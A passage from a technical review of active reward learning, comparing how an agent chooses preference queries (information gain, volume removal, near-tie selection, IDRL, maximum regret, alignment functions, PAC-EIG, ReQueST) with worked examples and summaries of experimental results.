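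Predictive variance ranks questions in the same order as information gain as long as all answers are equally noisy. If ratings of C had a noise variance of 9, C's information gain would drop to 0.35 nats, well below B's, but its predictive variance would still be the highest. Both scores take little computation. The variance that remains after a numerical answer doesn't depend on what the answer is, so the agent doesn't have to consider each possible answer separately.

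### Cutting down the possible rewards

A comparison has no numerical answer, so its score has to come from the probabilities of the possible choices. Much of the work on comparisons assumes a linear reward, R(τ) = w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) lists features of a trajectory, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and w holds the unknown weights. The ICML tutorial slides *Learning Objectives and Preferences* describe each comparison as a cut through the space of possible weights. If ψ = Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂) is the difference in features, the person prefers τ₁ when w·ψ is positive and τ₂ when it is negative. An error-free answer would rule out all the weights on one side of the cut, while a noisy answer only makes them less probable.

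In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose the comparison that removes the most volume from this space. Their objective, as the ICML slides give it, is

max over ψ of min{ E[1 − f_ψ(w)], E[1 − f₋ψ(w)] }, where f_ψ(w) = min(1, exp(w·ψ)).

An answer in favour of τ₁ multiplies the agent's belief in w by f_ψ(w). This factor is 1 if w agrees with the answer and shrinks towards 0 the more strongly w disagrees. Because the agent takes the minimum over the two answers, a question has to be useful whichever way the person responds. The agent composes both trajectories instead of picking them from a list, so every question requires a search over a continuous, high-dimensional space of actions. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of rounds needed. In a driving simulation, their method found the desired reward faster than methods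 that did not compose their own queries.

Later versions of volume removal use ordinary answer probabilities instead of f and average over the answers. The score of a query Q then becomes

V(Q) = 1 − Σ_q P(q | Q)²,

where P(q | Q) is the probability of answer q averaged over the agent's belief about w. With two options, V depends only on how evenly the agent's prediction is split, and it peaks at 0.5 when the prediction is 50–50.

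*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that this version gives the highest possible score to showing the person the same trajectory twice. Every w gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the agent's belief in every w. This removes half the volume, the most any two-way comparison can remove on average. But the agent then rescales its belief so that the probabilities add up to 1, which restores the original belief. The 2017 formula avoids this flaw because identical trajectories make ψ zero and f equal to 1 everywhere, giving a score of zero. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the later version works in practice only because the search tends to get stuck on a more useful query before it finds the best-scoring one.

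Pairs that are merely similar also cause trouble. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2021) describes a car that is learning how fast to merge and assigns equal probability to every speed from 20 to 30 mph. Asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would split this range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

### Separating ignorance from noise

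Information gain avoids these questions. For a comparison, it is

I = H(w) − E_q[H(w | q)] = H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | Q, w)],

where H is entropy. The first expression is the definition, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights. The second always has the same value but is easier to compute. It takes the agent's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the reward. What remains is noise in the person's choice, and the agent can't learn anything from noise.

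Suppose only two reward functions are possible and the agent considers them equally likely. For each of three comparisons, the table gives the chance that the person picks the first trajectory under each reward function, along with entropies in bits.

| Chance under reward 1 / reward 2 | Volume removed | Uncertainty of the answer | Uncertainty if the reward were known | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
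| 90% / 10% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% / 30% | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Volume removal scores the first two comparisons equally because the agent can't predict the answer to either. But an answer to the 90/10 comparison moves the agent's belief from 50–50 to 90–10, while an answer to the 50/50 comparison doesn't change it. Volume removal even ranks the 50/50 comparison above the 99/30 one, which would give the agent nearly half a bit of information.

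To compute information gain for a more complicated belief, the agent draws M samples of w and evaluates

I ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | Q, w) log₂[P(q | Q, w) / P̄(q | Q)],

where P̄ is the average probability over the samples. Volume removal uses the same probabilities, so the two take about the same amount of computation. Bıyık and colleagues avoided the continuous search by generating 500,000 random comparisons in advance and scoring all of them. With 100 samples of w, that means 50 million comparison probabilities per question, which a modern computer handles easily.

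They tested information gain and volume removal with simulated users on four tasks, including driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm. In all four, the agent learned the weights faster with information gain. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because identical trajectories no longer got the best score, but information gain still performed better.

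One user study compared questions chosen by information gain with questions chosen by volume removal. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, and participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned through information gain. These results depend on the answer model, which is the agent's only way to tell which questions are easy. If the model's β is too high, the agent will predict clear answers to questions that people find hard.

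Both criteria are greedy, meaning they evaluate only the next question, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. The 2019 paper claimed that greedy information gain is nearly as informative as the best sequence. Bıyık and colleagues dropped this claim in 2021, noting that it requires a mathematical property, adaptive submodularity, that does not hold. The property fails because an answer can make a later question more valuable. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only for the volume removed before rescaling, which is a poor measure of what the agent has learned.

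The same issue affects their rule for when to stop. They assign each question a cost in bits, and the agent stops when no question gains more than it costs. Their proof that this is optimal compares stopping with asking a fixed number of further questions, but an agent can also decide after each answer whether to go on. Suppose it is 90% sure of reward 1, and its only available question is the 90/10 comparison, at a cost of 0.25 bits. The question gains 0.21 bits, so the agent stops. But the answer has an 18% chance of contradicting its belief and leaving it at 50–50, where asking again would gain 0.53 bits. If the agent asks once, and asks again only after a contradicting answer, it gains on average about 0.01 bits more than the questions cost. A rule that considers one question at a time can therefore stop too soon, though the loss in this example is tiny.

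### The case for near-ties

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) seem to give the opposite advice. They argue that the agent should ask about near-ties, pairs of options with almost the same reward, because the order within those pairs is most in doubt.

The setting is reward model training for language models, where each query shows two responses to the same prompt. Each pair has a feature vector z, and the difference between the two rewards is z·w for some weight vector w. The analysis assumes that this linear model is correct, labellers' errors follow a known curve such as Bradley–Terry, the pool of pairs is fixed, and no pair is tied. The goal is to predict the better response in every pair, so the agent needs only the sign of z·w for each one.

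For this goal, the size of the agent's uncertainty about a pair matters less than whether it includes zero. Say the agent believes that the reward difference is between 1 and 5 for one pair of essays and between −0.2 and 0.2 for a pair of poems. It is far more uncertain about the essays, but it already knows which essay is better. Zhao and Jun propose a simple greedy rule that scores each pair by

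D(z) − |z·ŵ|,

where ŵ is the current estimate of the weights and D(z) is half the width of the confidence interval. The essays score 2 − 3 = −1 and the poems 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, so the agent asks about the poems. Computing this takes one estimate and one interval per pair, with no sampling.

Their main guarantee covers a more elaborate algorithm. It works in rounds, spreads its queries so as to settle the remaining pairs quickly, and drops each pair once its sign is clear. At the end it asks all the selected questions a second time, because the confidence bound holds only for questions chosen without looking at the answers. With high probability it then gets every pair right. Apart from logarithmic factors and some further terms, the number of answers it needs is proportional to

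ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (z·w)²,

where λ is the share of queries that each pair receives and H(λ) is the information about w that those shares provide. The squared difference in the denominator means that a pair half as far from a tie can take four times as many answers. Zhao and Jun also proved a lower bound, which shows that no method with the same reliability can improve on this term by more than a constant factor. That factor grows with the largest reward difference in the pool. The algorithm also has to know beforehand roughly how lopsided the most lopsided pair is.

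For the greedy rule they worked out one special case, in which each pair depends on a different weight. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, with a reward difference of 0.1 in one and 1 in all the others. A method that looks only at the width of the intervals keeps asking about every pair until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of 10,000 answers. The greedy rule drops the easy pairs early and needs on the order of 200. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

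They also tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, training a linear reward on top of a frozen language model. The greedy rule's reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those of five other methods. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses, two independent reward models scored the greedy rule's picks higher than those of all five competitors, though some differences were within the margin of error.

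Choosing near-ties is not enough on its own, however. One of the five competitors always asks about the pair with the smallest estimated difference. On the Anthropic data it started slowly but eventually caught up. In a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, it did much worse than every other method. The hard pairs all had nearly the same features, so it kept asking about the same few aspects of the reward and learned little about the rest. The greedy rule avoids this because D(z) favors unexplored features.

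### When the two views conflict

Information gain and the near-tie rule both rate a pair highly when it is a tie only on average and the possible rewards disagree strongly about it, as in the table's 90/10 comparison. They conflict when two options are about equally good under every plausible reward. Information gain then scores the pair near zero, while the near-tie rule can keep selecting it until it is clear which option is better. Identical trajectories are the extreme case, which Zhao and Jun exclude by assuming that there are no exact ties.

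The essays and poems show how large the conflict can be. If the intervals above span two standard deviations on either side of the mean of a Gaussian belief, and answers follow a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a question about the poems gives the agent about 0.002 bits of information. A question about the essays gives it about 0.04 bits, roughly twenty times as much, because the agent already knows which essay is better but another answer still helps it work out by how much.

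The better choice depends on what the reward model is for. If the order of every pair matters equally, the agent eventually has to learn which poem is better. With a true difference of 0.1, the better poem wins only 52.5% of the time, and distinguishing that from a coin flip takes about 1,600 answers to that question alone. If the agent only has to choose good options, picking the wrong poem loses just 0.1 of reward, and those answers would be more useful on other questions. The calculation also assumes that each repeat of a question gets an independent answer, which may not be true of a person who cannot see any difference between the two options.

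### Rewards that are not linear

A linear reward makes the calculations easy but cannot represent many ordinary preferences. In the mini-golf task, where the robot controls only the speed and angle of its shot, a linear reward can favour harder shots or shots further to the left, but it cannot favour a medium-strength shot down the middle over all others.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaced the linear reward with a Gaussian process. They approximate the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the most probable reward function, whose spread comes from the curvature around that peak (a Laplace approximation). For two trajectories with estimated rewards μ₁ and μ₂, the information gain is then approximately

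h(Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2σ² + g)]) − m.

Here h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ sets the noise in the answers. The term g is the variance of the agent's belief about the reward difference, and m is a closed-form estimate of the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known. For identical trajectories, g is zero and m is 1, so the gain is zero. Among pairs with equal estimated rewards, the gain rises with g, so the agent asks about the pair whose reward difference it is least sure of.

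With the formula, the agent doesn't have to sample whole reward functions for every candidate pair. The Gaussian process itself takes more computation, because its matrices have two rows for every past comparison, and the method becomes slow when trajectories have many features. In the mini-golf study, ten people each assigned their own scores to eight targets. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process correctly predicted 74% of their answers to new comparisons, compared with 62% for a linear reward learned from questions that were also chosen by information gain. People rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 with the Gaussian process and 3.4 with the linear reward.

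Neural networks can handle many more features, but according to Bıyık and colleagues they typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. They also come with no built-in measure of uncertainty. The usual substitute is ensemble disagreement. The agent trains M networks on the same answers, starting each from different random weights, and asks the question on which their predictions vary most:

(1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²,

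where pₘ is network m's probability that the first trajectory wins and p̄ is the average over the networks. When the networks differ only slightly, information gain in bits is approximately this variance divided by 1.39·p̄(1 − p̄), so the two scores are closely related.

Some implementations compare the networks' yes-or-no votes instead of their probabilities, which discards useful information about how confident each network is. Two networks that predict 51% and 49% cast opposite votes, as do two that predict 90% and 10%, but the information gain is 0.0003 bits for the first pair and 0.53 bits for the second. Scoring a candidate query takes only M predictions, but the agent has to retrain all M networks as answers come in, so ensembles are often small.

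Preference EKF, the algorithm in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoids training several networks because it tracks uncertainty along only some of the directions in which the parameters can move, 200 in most of the experiments. A small network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters, so a full covariance matrix would have about 29 million entries, compared with 40,000 for the 200 directions. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the agent's Gaussian belief much as the robot updated its estimate of a single reward. To do this, it treats the predicted probability p as locally linear in the parameters, with slope

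p(1 − p)[∇R(τ₁) − ∇R(τ₂)],

where ∇R(τ) describes how the predicted return changes with the parameters. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the agent predicts a tie, which is why near-ties can move the model most. But the bracket is zero for identical trajectories, so a tie between two copies of the same thing moves nothing.

Once it has this belief, the agent can draw any number of sample networks and use them to calculate information gain. The experiments covered 12 tasks from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded trajectories from simulated robots and mazes. The agent started with 8 comparisons and chose 60 more, which were answered by a simulated annotator that made mistakes roughly 5% to 15% of the time. Preference EKF predicted new answers significantly better than an ensemble of five networks and two other methods, and about as well as a method that samples possible weights for the network's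 last layer. That method took 780 minutes, compared with 12 for Preference EKF, mainly because Preference EKF learns from each new answer without reprocessing the old ones. Preference EKF was also about five times as fast as the ensemble. However, its results were sensitive to the assumed noise levels, and none of the methods did well on labels from a crowd of people with different preferences.

The same experiments compared information gain with disagreement between votes and with the entropy of the predicted answer. (For two options, entropy ranks questions exactly as V(Q) does, since both are higher the closer the prediction is to 50–50.) Information gain produced the most accurate reward models overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy, although Preference EKF's advantage over its own random-query version was not statistically significant. The more accurate reward models did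 not produce noticeably better policies. Policies trained on the different methods' reward models all performed as well as, or slightly worse than, a policy trained on the true reward.

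## Which query helps most in choosing a policy?

The agent uses its reward model only to choose a policy, and many different reward functions lead to the same choice. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, show this in a driving simulation that scores each path by a weighted sum of four features. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and compared each with a simulated user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths (how much worse each was for the user than the best path) clustered around a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously. An answer to a query can therefore rule out a large share of the possible weights without changing what the car does.

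Information gain about the reward function doesn't account for how an answer would affect the agent's behaviour. Several other criteria score queries by this effect. Unlike the value of information, they only rank the available queries and don't measure how much an answer is worth.

### The difference between two policies

Lindner and colleagues call their method Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL). Each round has four steps:

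1. The agent draws several reward functions from its current belief.
2. It uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy for each of them. Any of these policies could plausibly be the best one.
3. It picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. It asks the query whose answer should reduce that uncertainty the most, and updates its belief.

With D for the answers so far and y for the answer to query q, steps 3 and 4 are

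(π₁, π₂) = argmax over π, π′ of H[G(π) − G(π′) | D],

q* = argmax over q of I[G(π₁) − G(π₂); y | q, D],

where H is entropy, I is information gain and G(π) is the expected return of policy π.

A more direct criterion would be information gain about which policy is optimal. Lindner and colleagues rejected it because keeping a probability for every possible policy is intractable, and because the agent would use queries to distinguish policies with almost the same return, where a wrong choice loses almost nothing. Information gain about the two returns would not work either. In the two-route example, the agent would learn a lot about each route's return from C's reward, but nothing about which return is higher.

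When the belief about rewards is a Gaussian process, both steps have an exact formula. Let d be the difference between the two policies' expected visits to each state, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the agent's belief about the rewards. The difference in return then has variance dᵀΣd. A query that combines state rewards with weights c, and whose answer has noise variance σ², reduces this to

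dᵀΣd − (dᵀΣc)² / (cᵀΣc + σ²).

The numerator is the squared covariance between the answer and the difference in return, and the denominator is the total variance of the answer. The answer to a good query depends almost entirely on the difference in return.

In the food-gathering grid, d is zero for the cherry and the pear, so only ratings of the apple and the corn can reduce the variance. IDRL therefore needs two queries instead of four.

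In the two-route example, the difference in return is A − B, which has a variance of 5 before any query. For a noise variance of 1, the table compares what the robot learns from each query about the rewards with what it learns about this difference.

| Query | Gain about the rewards (nats) | Variance of A − B afterwards | Gain about A − B (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of A | 0.35 | 4.5 | 0.05 |
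| Reward of B | 0.80 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| Reward of C | 1.15 | 5 | 0 |
| Return of the right route | 1.32 | 3.86 | 0.13 |
| Right route's return minus left's | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Asking for the return of the right route is the most informative query about the rewards but a poor one for choosing a route. The answer includes the reward at B, but also the reward at C, which adds variance and is irrelevant to the choice. If the robot can ask only about single states, it should ask about B.

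The formula does not depend on how far apart the two expected returns are. If A had a mean of 10 instead of 1, the left route would almost certainly be better, yet every number in the table would stay the same. IDRL handles this case in step 2, where the right route would almost never become a candidate because it would be best for only about four in a million sampled reward functions.

Sampling can also miss a policy that has a good chance of being the best. In the original example, the right route is best for about a third of the reward functions. Lindner and colleagues usually drew five samples per round, and all five would favour the same route about one time in seven. The robot would then have only one candidate route, so its choice of query would be arbitrary until it drew new samples.

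### How well it worked

Lindner and colleagues used simulated oracles throughout and varied the type of query. For ratings and comparisons of single states, they generated 10-by-10 grids with random walls and 20 objects of ten types, some of which the agent might be unable to reach. Over 30 random runs, IDRL found better policies with fewer queries than the other methods. Its reward model was usually less accurate over the whole grid, because it made no queries about objects that could not affect the policy.

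To test comparisons of trajectories, they sampled 200 reward functions in a driving simulator and treated every pair of the resulting policies as a possible query. IDRL again did best, but its lead over information gain about the reward was small.

The clearest gains came from ratings of short clips. A simulated robot, either a swimmer or a four-legged "ant", had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table gives the regret after 20 queries and the approximate running times. "Updates" is the number of times IDRL recomputed its candidate policies.

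| Method | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 | 2–3 hours |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2–3 hours |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 | 2–3 hours |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 | 20 hours (swimmer), 10 hours (ant) |
| IDRL, 20 updates | 2.4 | 2.2 | 40 hours |

IDRL first queried clips near the robot's starting position, because the early policies hardly moved, and shifted to other parts of the corridor as the policies improved. The competing methods spread their queries over the whole corridor. With only four updates, IDRL's regret was 2.8 for the swimmer, nearly as good as with more frequent planning, and 5 for the ant, which was noticeably worse.

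For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and kept a Gaussian belief over the weights of its last layer only. They also kept training the same three candidate policies instead of starting new ones for every query. They tested this version on eight simulated control tasks with 1,400 comparisons of clips. On average it learned good policies faster than choosing queries at random or by information gain about the reward, but the results varied by task. It was clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop, about equal on a two-legged walker, and worse than random queries on the running robot HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah result is surprising because they had tuned the settings only on that task. Each run took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods, because the agent had to train four policies instead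 of one.

### Looking for the best attempt

When a person rates whole attempts at a task, the agent can simply look for the attempt with the highest rating. Daniel, Viering and colleagues took this approach in *Active Reward Learning*, where a five-fingered robot hand had to pick up a small box filled with metal bars. The robot could not see the box. Its reward model, a Gaussian process, predicted a person's rating of a grasp from the forces at the fingertips.

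After each batch of 15 grasps, the robot looked for the one with the highest probability of improvement,

Φ[(μ(o) − f* − ξ) / σ(o)],

where μ(o) and σ(o) are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted rating for outcome o, f* is the best rating so far, and ξ is a constant that encourages exploration. It then repeated the grasp for the person to rate, but only if the prediction's standard deviation was more than three times that of the noise in the ratings. If the grasp with the highest score already had a rating, the robot asked nothing more until the next batch.

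In three trials of 150 grasps each, the robot learned to lift the box reliably with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. A thumb joint failed during the third trial, so the robot had to find a different grasp and asked for many more ratings while it did. A simple hand-written reward based on the same forces also taught the robot to pick up the box, but not to keep it the right way up.

This approach works because the person rates the same kind of thing that the robot has to choose. If the agent asks about single states or short clips, the one with the highest reward need not belong to the best policy. Lindner and colleagues built a small environment with two paths to show this. Every state on one path has a reward of 0.8. The other path has a lower average reward but contains a state with a higher reward, so an agent that searches for the highest reward concentrates on the wrong path. The same problem may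 explain why expected improvement, which is closely related to probability of improvement, did no better than random queries in the corridor.

In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) proposed expected policy divergence, a criterion based directly on the policy. For each candidate query, the agent assumes an optimistic answer, works out the policy it would then adopt, and measures how far that policy is from its current one. It chooses the query that would change its policy the most. Daniel and colleagues tested the criterion on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

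However, two policies can act differently in many states and earn the same return, so a large change in the policy is not always an improvement. Assuming optimistic answers can also give useful queries low scores. Suppose the robot in the two-route example assumes that each answer will be one standard deviation above its mean, which makes the assumed answer 2 for both A and B. An answer of 2 about B would make the robot switch to the right route, so B gets a high score. An answer of 2 about A would keep it on the left route, so A gets a score of zero, even though a low answer about A could make it switch.

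In Lindner and colleagues' grids, IDRL found better policies than expected policy divergence did. Their version of expected policy divergence had to solve a new planning problem for every candidate query, so it was too slow for the corridor and the larger control tasks.

### Comparing two possible mistakes

The criterion of Wilde and colleagues takes account of how much a wrong choice would cost. Suppose the agent finds path P, the best path under weights w_P, but the user's true weights are w_Q. The regret is then

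r(w_P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q / lowest possible cost under w_Q.

If P costs this user 30 and the best path costs 20, the regret is 1.5. (This is a ratio, whereas regret elsewhere in the field is usually a difference in returns.) The agent shows the user the two paths P and Q that maximise

P(w_P) · P(w_Q) · [r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P)],

where P(w) is the probability of weights w given the answers so far. Both sets of weights must be plausible, and each path must be a bad choice if the other set is correct. Whichever path the user rejects, the agent has made a potentially expensive mistake less likely.

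Finding the best pair exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so Wilde and colleagues drew 200 sets of weights for the driving tasks, computed the best path for each in advance, and searched the 40,000 resulting pairs. They compared this approach with choosing questions by information gain about the weights on three simulated tasks, with ten questions per run and 200 runs per task.

With four driving features, the two methods led to equally good paths, although information gain estimated the weights more accurately. With a longer list of driving features, the regret criterion's typical path error was close to zero after eight questions, while the median error with information gain was still about 5% after ten. In the third task, a robot crossed a space with 18 areas where the user might or might not want it to drive. The regret criterion found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions,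 while information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight. Neither method estimated the weights well in this task, so the advantage came entirely from asking about weights that changed the path.

The regret criterion's questions were also easier to answer. In the simple driving task, the simulated user chose the truly better path 94% of the time with the regret criterion and 84% with information gain. Two paths that differ greatly in reward are easy to tell apart, so the criterion favors easy questions even though it has no term for difficulty.

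Lindner and colleagues got weaker results when they tested the regret criterion in their own driving experiments. They had replaced the ratio with a difference, because a ratio is not meaningful when returns can be negative, and had also used a different reward model. Wilde and colleagues had not published their code, so Lindner and colleagues could not find out which change mattered.

### Rewards that lead to equivalent behaviour

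Choosing queries to find the best policy in one environment can leave the agent unprepared for another. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises. Wilde and colleagues tested generalisation by moving the other car to five new starting positions. Path error in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new scenes, compared with 0.28 for error in the weights. In the task with the 18 areas, neither error predicted path error for new start and goal positions, because a new route could pass through areas that the robot had never needed to learn about.

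Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer say which differences between reward functions matter and where. The designer supplies an alignment function f(w, w′), which is high when two reward functions behave alike. The ideal query would bring the agent's reward model into line with the true reward function, but the agent does not know the true one. Ellis and colleagues therefore let a random draw from the agent's belief stand in for it. The agent chooses the query after which two random draws should agree best:

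score(Q) = Σ_q E[P(q | Q, w) · P(q | Q, w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)].

The expectations are over the agent's belief before it asks, so it can use one set of samples to score every query.

Suppose three reward functions are equally likely, and the first two always lead to the same behaviour. Let f be 0 for a pair of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour and −1 for a pair that do not. One error-free question would separate reward 1 from the other two, and another would separate reward 3 from the other two. Both have an information gain of 0.92 bits. After the question about reward 3, all remaining reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so that question scores 0, the highest possible. After the question about reward 1, there is a two-thirds chance that rewards 2 and 3 both remain, and two random draws from those differ half the time, so that question scores −1/3.

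Ellis and colleagues tried several alignment functions. One checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and another whether they assign similar probabilities to a set of trajectories. These comparisons and trajectories can come from the environment where the agent will eventually work, even if the person answers questions about a different environment. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the agent's belief in w.

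They tested this kind of transfer in three settings, all with simulated answers:

- **Artificial trajectories.** Each trajectory had 15 features, and ten of them followed a different distribution in the target domain.
- **A feeding robot.** The agent asked about the movements of one model of robot arm and had to learn where a different model should hold the spoon.
- **Writing quality.** The agent compared comments from a Reddit forum about pets' health and then had to judge comments from a forum about philosophy.

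In each setting, the new criterion led to reward functions that matched the true one in the target domain better than those learned with information gain, by up to 85%. The best alignment function was usually the one that matched the final measure, but in the Reddit test, the function based on predicted answers eventually did best on both measures. Ellis and colleagues measured how closely the learned and true reward functions agreed, but did not report the returns of policies trained on the learned ones.

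### Asking for demonstrations

An agent can also choose a starting state and ask an expert to demonstrate what to do from there. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) introduces a criterion for choosing that state, called PAC-EIG. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to the aim of finding a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. "EIG" stands for "expected information gain".

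A query's information gain about the policy's total regret can be zero even when the policy is certainly wrong. Bajgar and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a safe action with a return of 0 or choose between two others, one with a return of 50 and one with a return of −100. It doesn't know which is which, so it takes the safe action. Its regret is 50 either way. Because the regret is already known, a demonstration would have zero information gain by this measure, even though it could show the agent which action returns 50.

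PAC-EIG avoids this by considering each alternative action separately. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The immediate regret of policy π relative to action a is

max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}.

In the example, the immediate regret relative to each risky action is either 50 or 0, so the agent has something to learn. It sorts each value into one of three classes: zero, below ε(1 − γ), or higher, where γ is the discount factor. It then asks for the demonstration with the highest information gain about the classes. The factor 1 − γ allows for errors that accumulate over time. With γ = 0.9, losing at most 0.01 at each step adds up to at most 0.1.

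Bajgar and colleagues proved that an agent using PAC-EIG will reach its target. As long as it has not, there must be a state where its action has a reasonable chance of being clearly wrong and also a reasonable chance of being right. The expert would behave differently in the two cases, so a demonstration there provides at least some minimum amount of information. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so this cannot go on forever. With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

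4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ[1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε)]²),

where h is an upper limit on the initial uncertainty and β measures how reliably the expert chooses the best action.

The proof establishes that the agent won't get stuck, but the bound is far too loose to use for planning. For the 10-by-10 grid in the paper's experiments, with ε and δ both 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion queries. A variant of PAC-EIG reached that target after about 50 queries, each showing a single expert action.

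An earlier rule, which selects demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, can get stuck. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a grid with a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert acts at random there, and the rule selected the same useless demonstration every time. PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

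The PAC-EIG variant that did well in the 10-by-10 grid multiplies each immediate regret by how often the policy is expected to visit the state. In that grid, the agent always started from one of two states, so large parts of the grid hardly mattered. Without this weighting, PAC-EIG did no better than information gain about the reward. In an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two kinds of criterion performed about equally well.

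Whether to ask for a whole demonstration depends on how much effort it takes the person. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a whole demonstration taught the agent more than a single action, but less than as many single actions as it contained, each from a state the agent had chosen. However, a person may find it easier to drive for a minute in a simulator than to judge dozens of unrelated snapshots.

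### What each criterion needs

| Criterion | Type of query | Planning | Other assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDRL (Lindner and colleagues) | Ratings or comparisons of states, clips or trajectories | A policy for each sampled reward function | Acting in the environment takes few resources |
| Expected policy divergence (Daniel and colleagues) | Ratings of trajectories | A new policy for every candidate query | An optimistic answer is a fair test of a query |
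| Maximum regret (Wilde and colleagues) | Comparisons of whole trajectories | The best path for each sampled set of weights, computed in advance | Costs are a weighted sum of known features |
| Alignment (Ellis and colleagues) | Any query with an answer model | None, for the alignment functions they tested | The designer has typical trajectories from the target environment |
| PAC-EIG (Bajgar and colleagues) | Expert demonstrations | Optimal action values for each sampled reward function | Known dynamics, a finite environment, and an expert with known β |

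The reliance on planning is a weakness even with plenty of computing time. In the driving tasks, the standard optimiser sometimes failed to return the best path for the given weights. Wilde and colleagues kept a list of other paths and used one whenever it scored better, and Lindner and colleagues did the same. Without this fix, the agent could ask the user to choose between two paths that nobody would want.

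Knowing the dynamics is a stronger requirement than being able to plan by trial and error. PAC-EIG needs the probability of every transition to work out what an expert would do under each possible reward function. IDRL only needs to run its candidate policies and count which states they visit, but that takes many steps in the environment. On a real robot, those steps could easily take longer than the person takes to answer the queries.

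## Can the agent ask about situations it has not visited?

Many of the methods so far choose questions from a fixed list, or pool, such as clips the agent has recorded or random trajectories generated in advance. In query synthesis, the agent instead constructs a question by searching all possible states or trajectories for a good one. The driving agent of Sadigh and colleagues did this, but it knew in advance how the cars would move. Query synthesis is harder when the agent has to learn how its environment works.

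A learner that constructs its own questions can need far fewer of them. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares constructing questions (synthesis) with choosing them from a pool, for yes-or-no labels without errors. Suppose a straight line divides a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side, and the pool consists of 1,000 points on a circle. The "yes" side may contain just one of these points, and the learner may then have to ask about nearly all of them to find it. But the "yes" side covers much more area outside the circle, so a learner that can ask about any point finds the line far sooner. Making the error ten times smaller takes about ten times as many questions with a pool, but only a fixed number of extra questions with synthesis. Synthesis helps less when the "yes" region is a tiny interval on a line, because the learner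 has to search for it either way.

### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It is meant for an agent that starts out knowing neither the rewards, nor the effects of its actions, nor which states are unsafe. It has three stages:

1. The agent uses recorded trajectories to train a generative model of initial states and a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
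2. The agent uses these models to construct imaginary trajectories. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four neural networks learns to predict the labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
3. The agent acts in the real environment, using the dynamics model and the learned rewards to plan.

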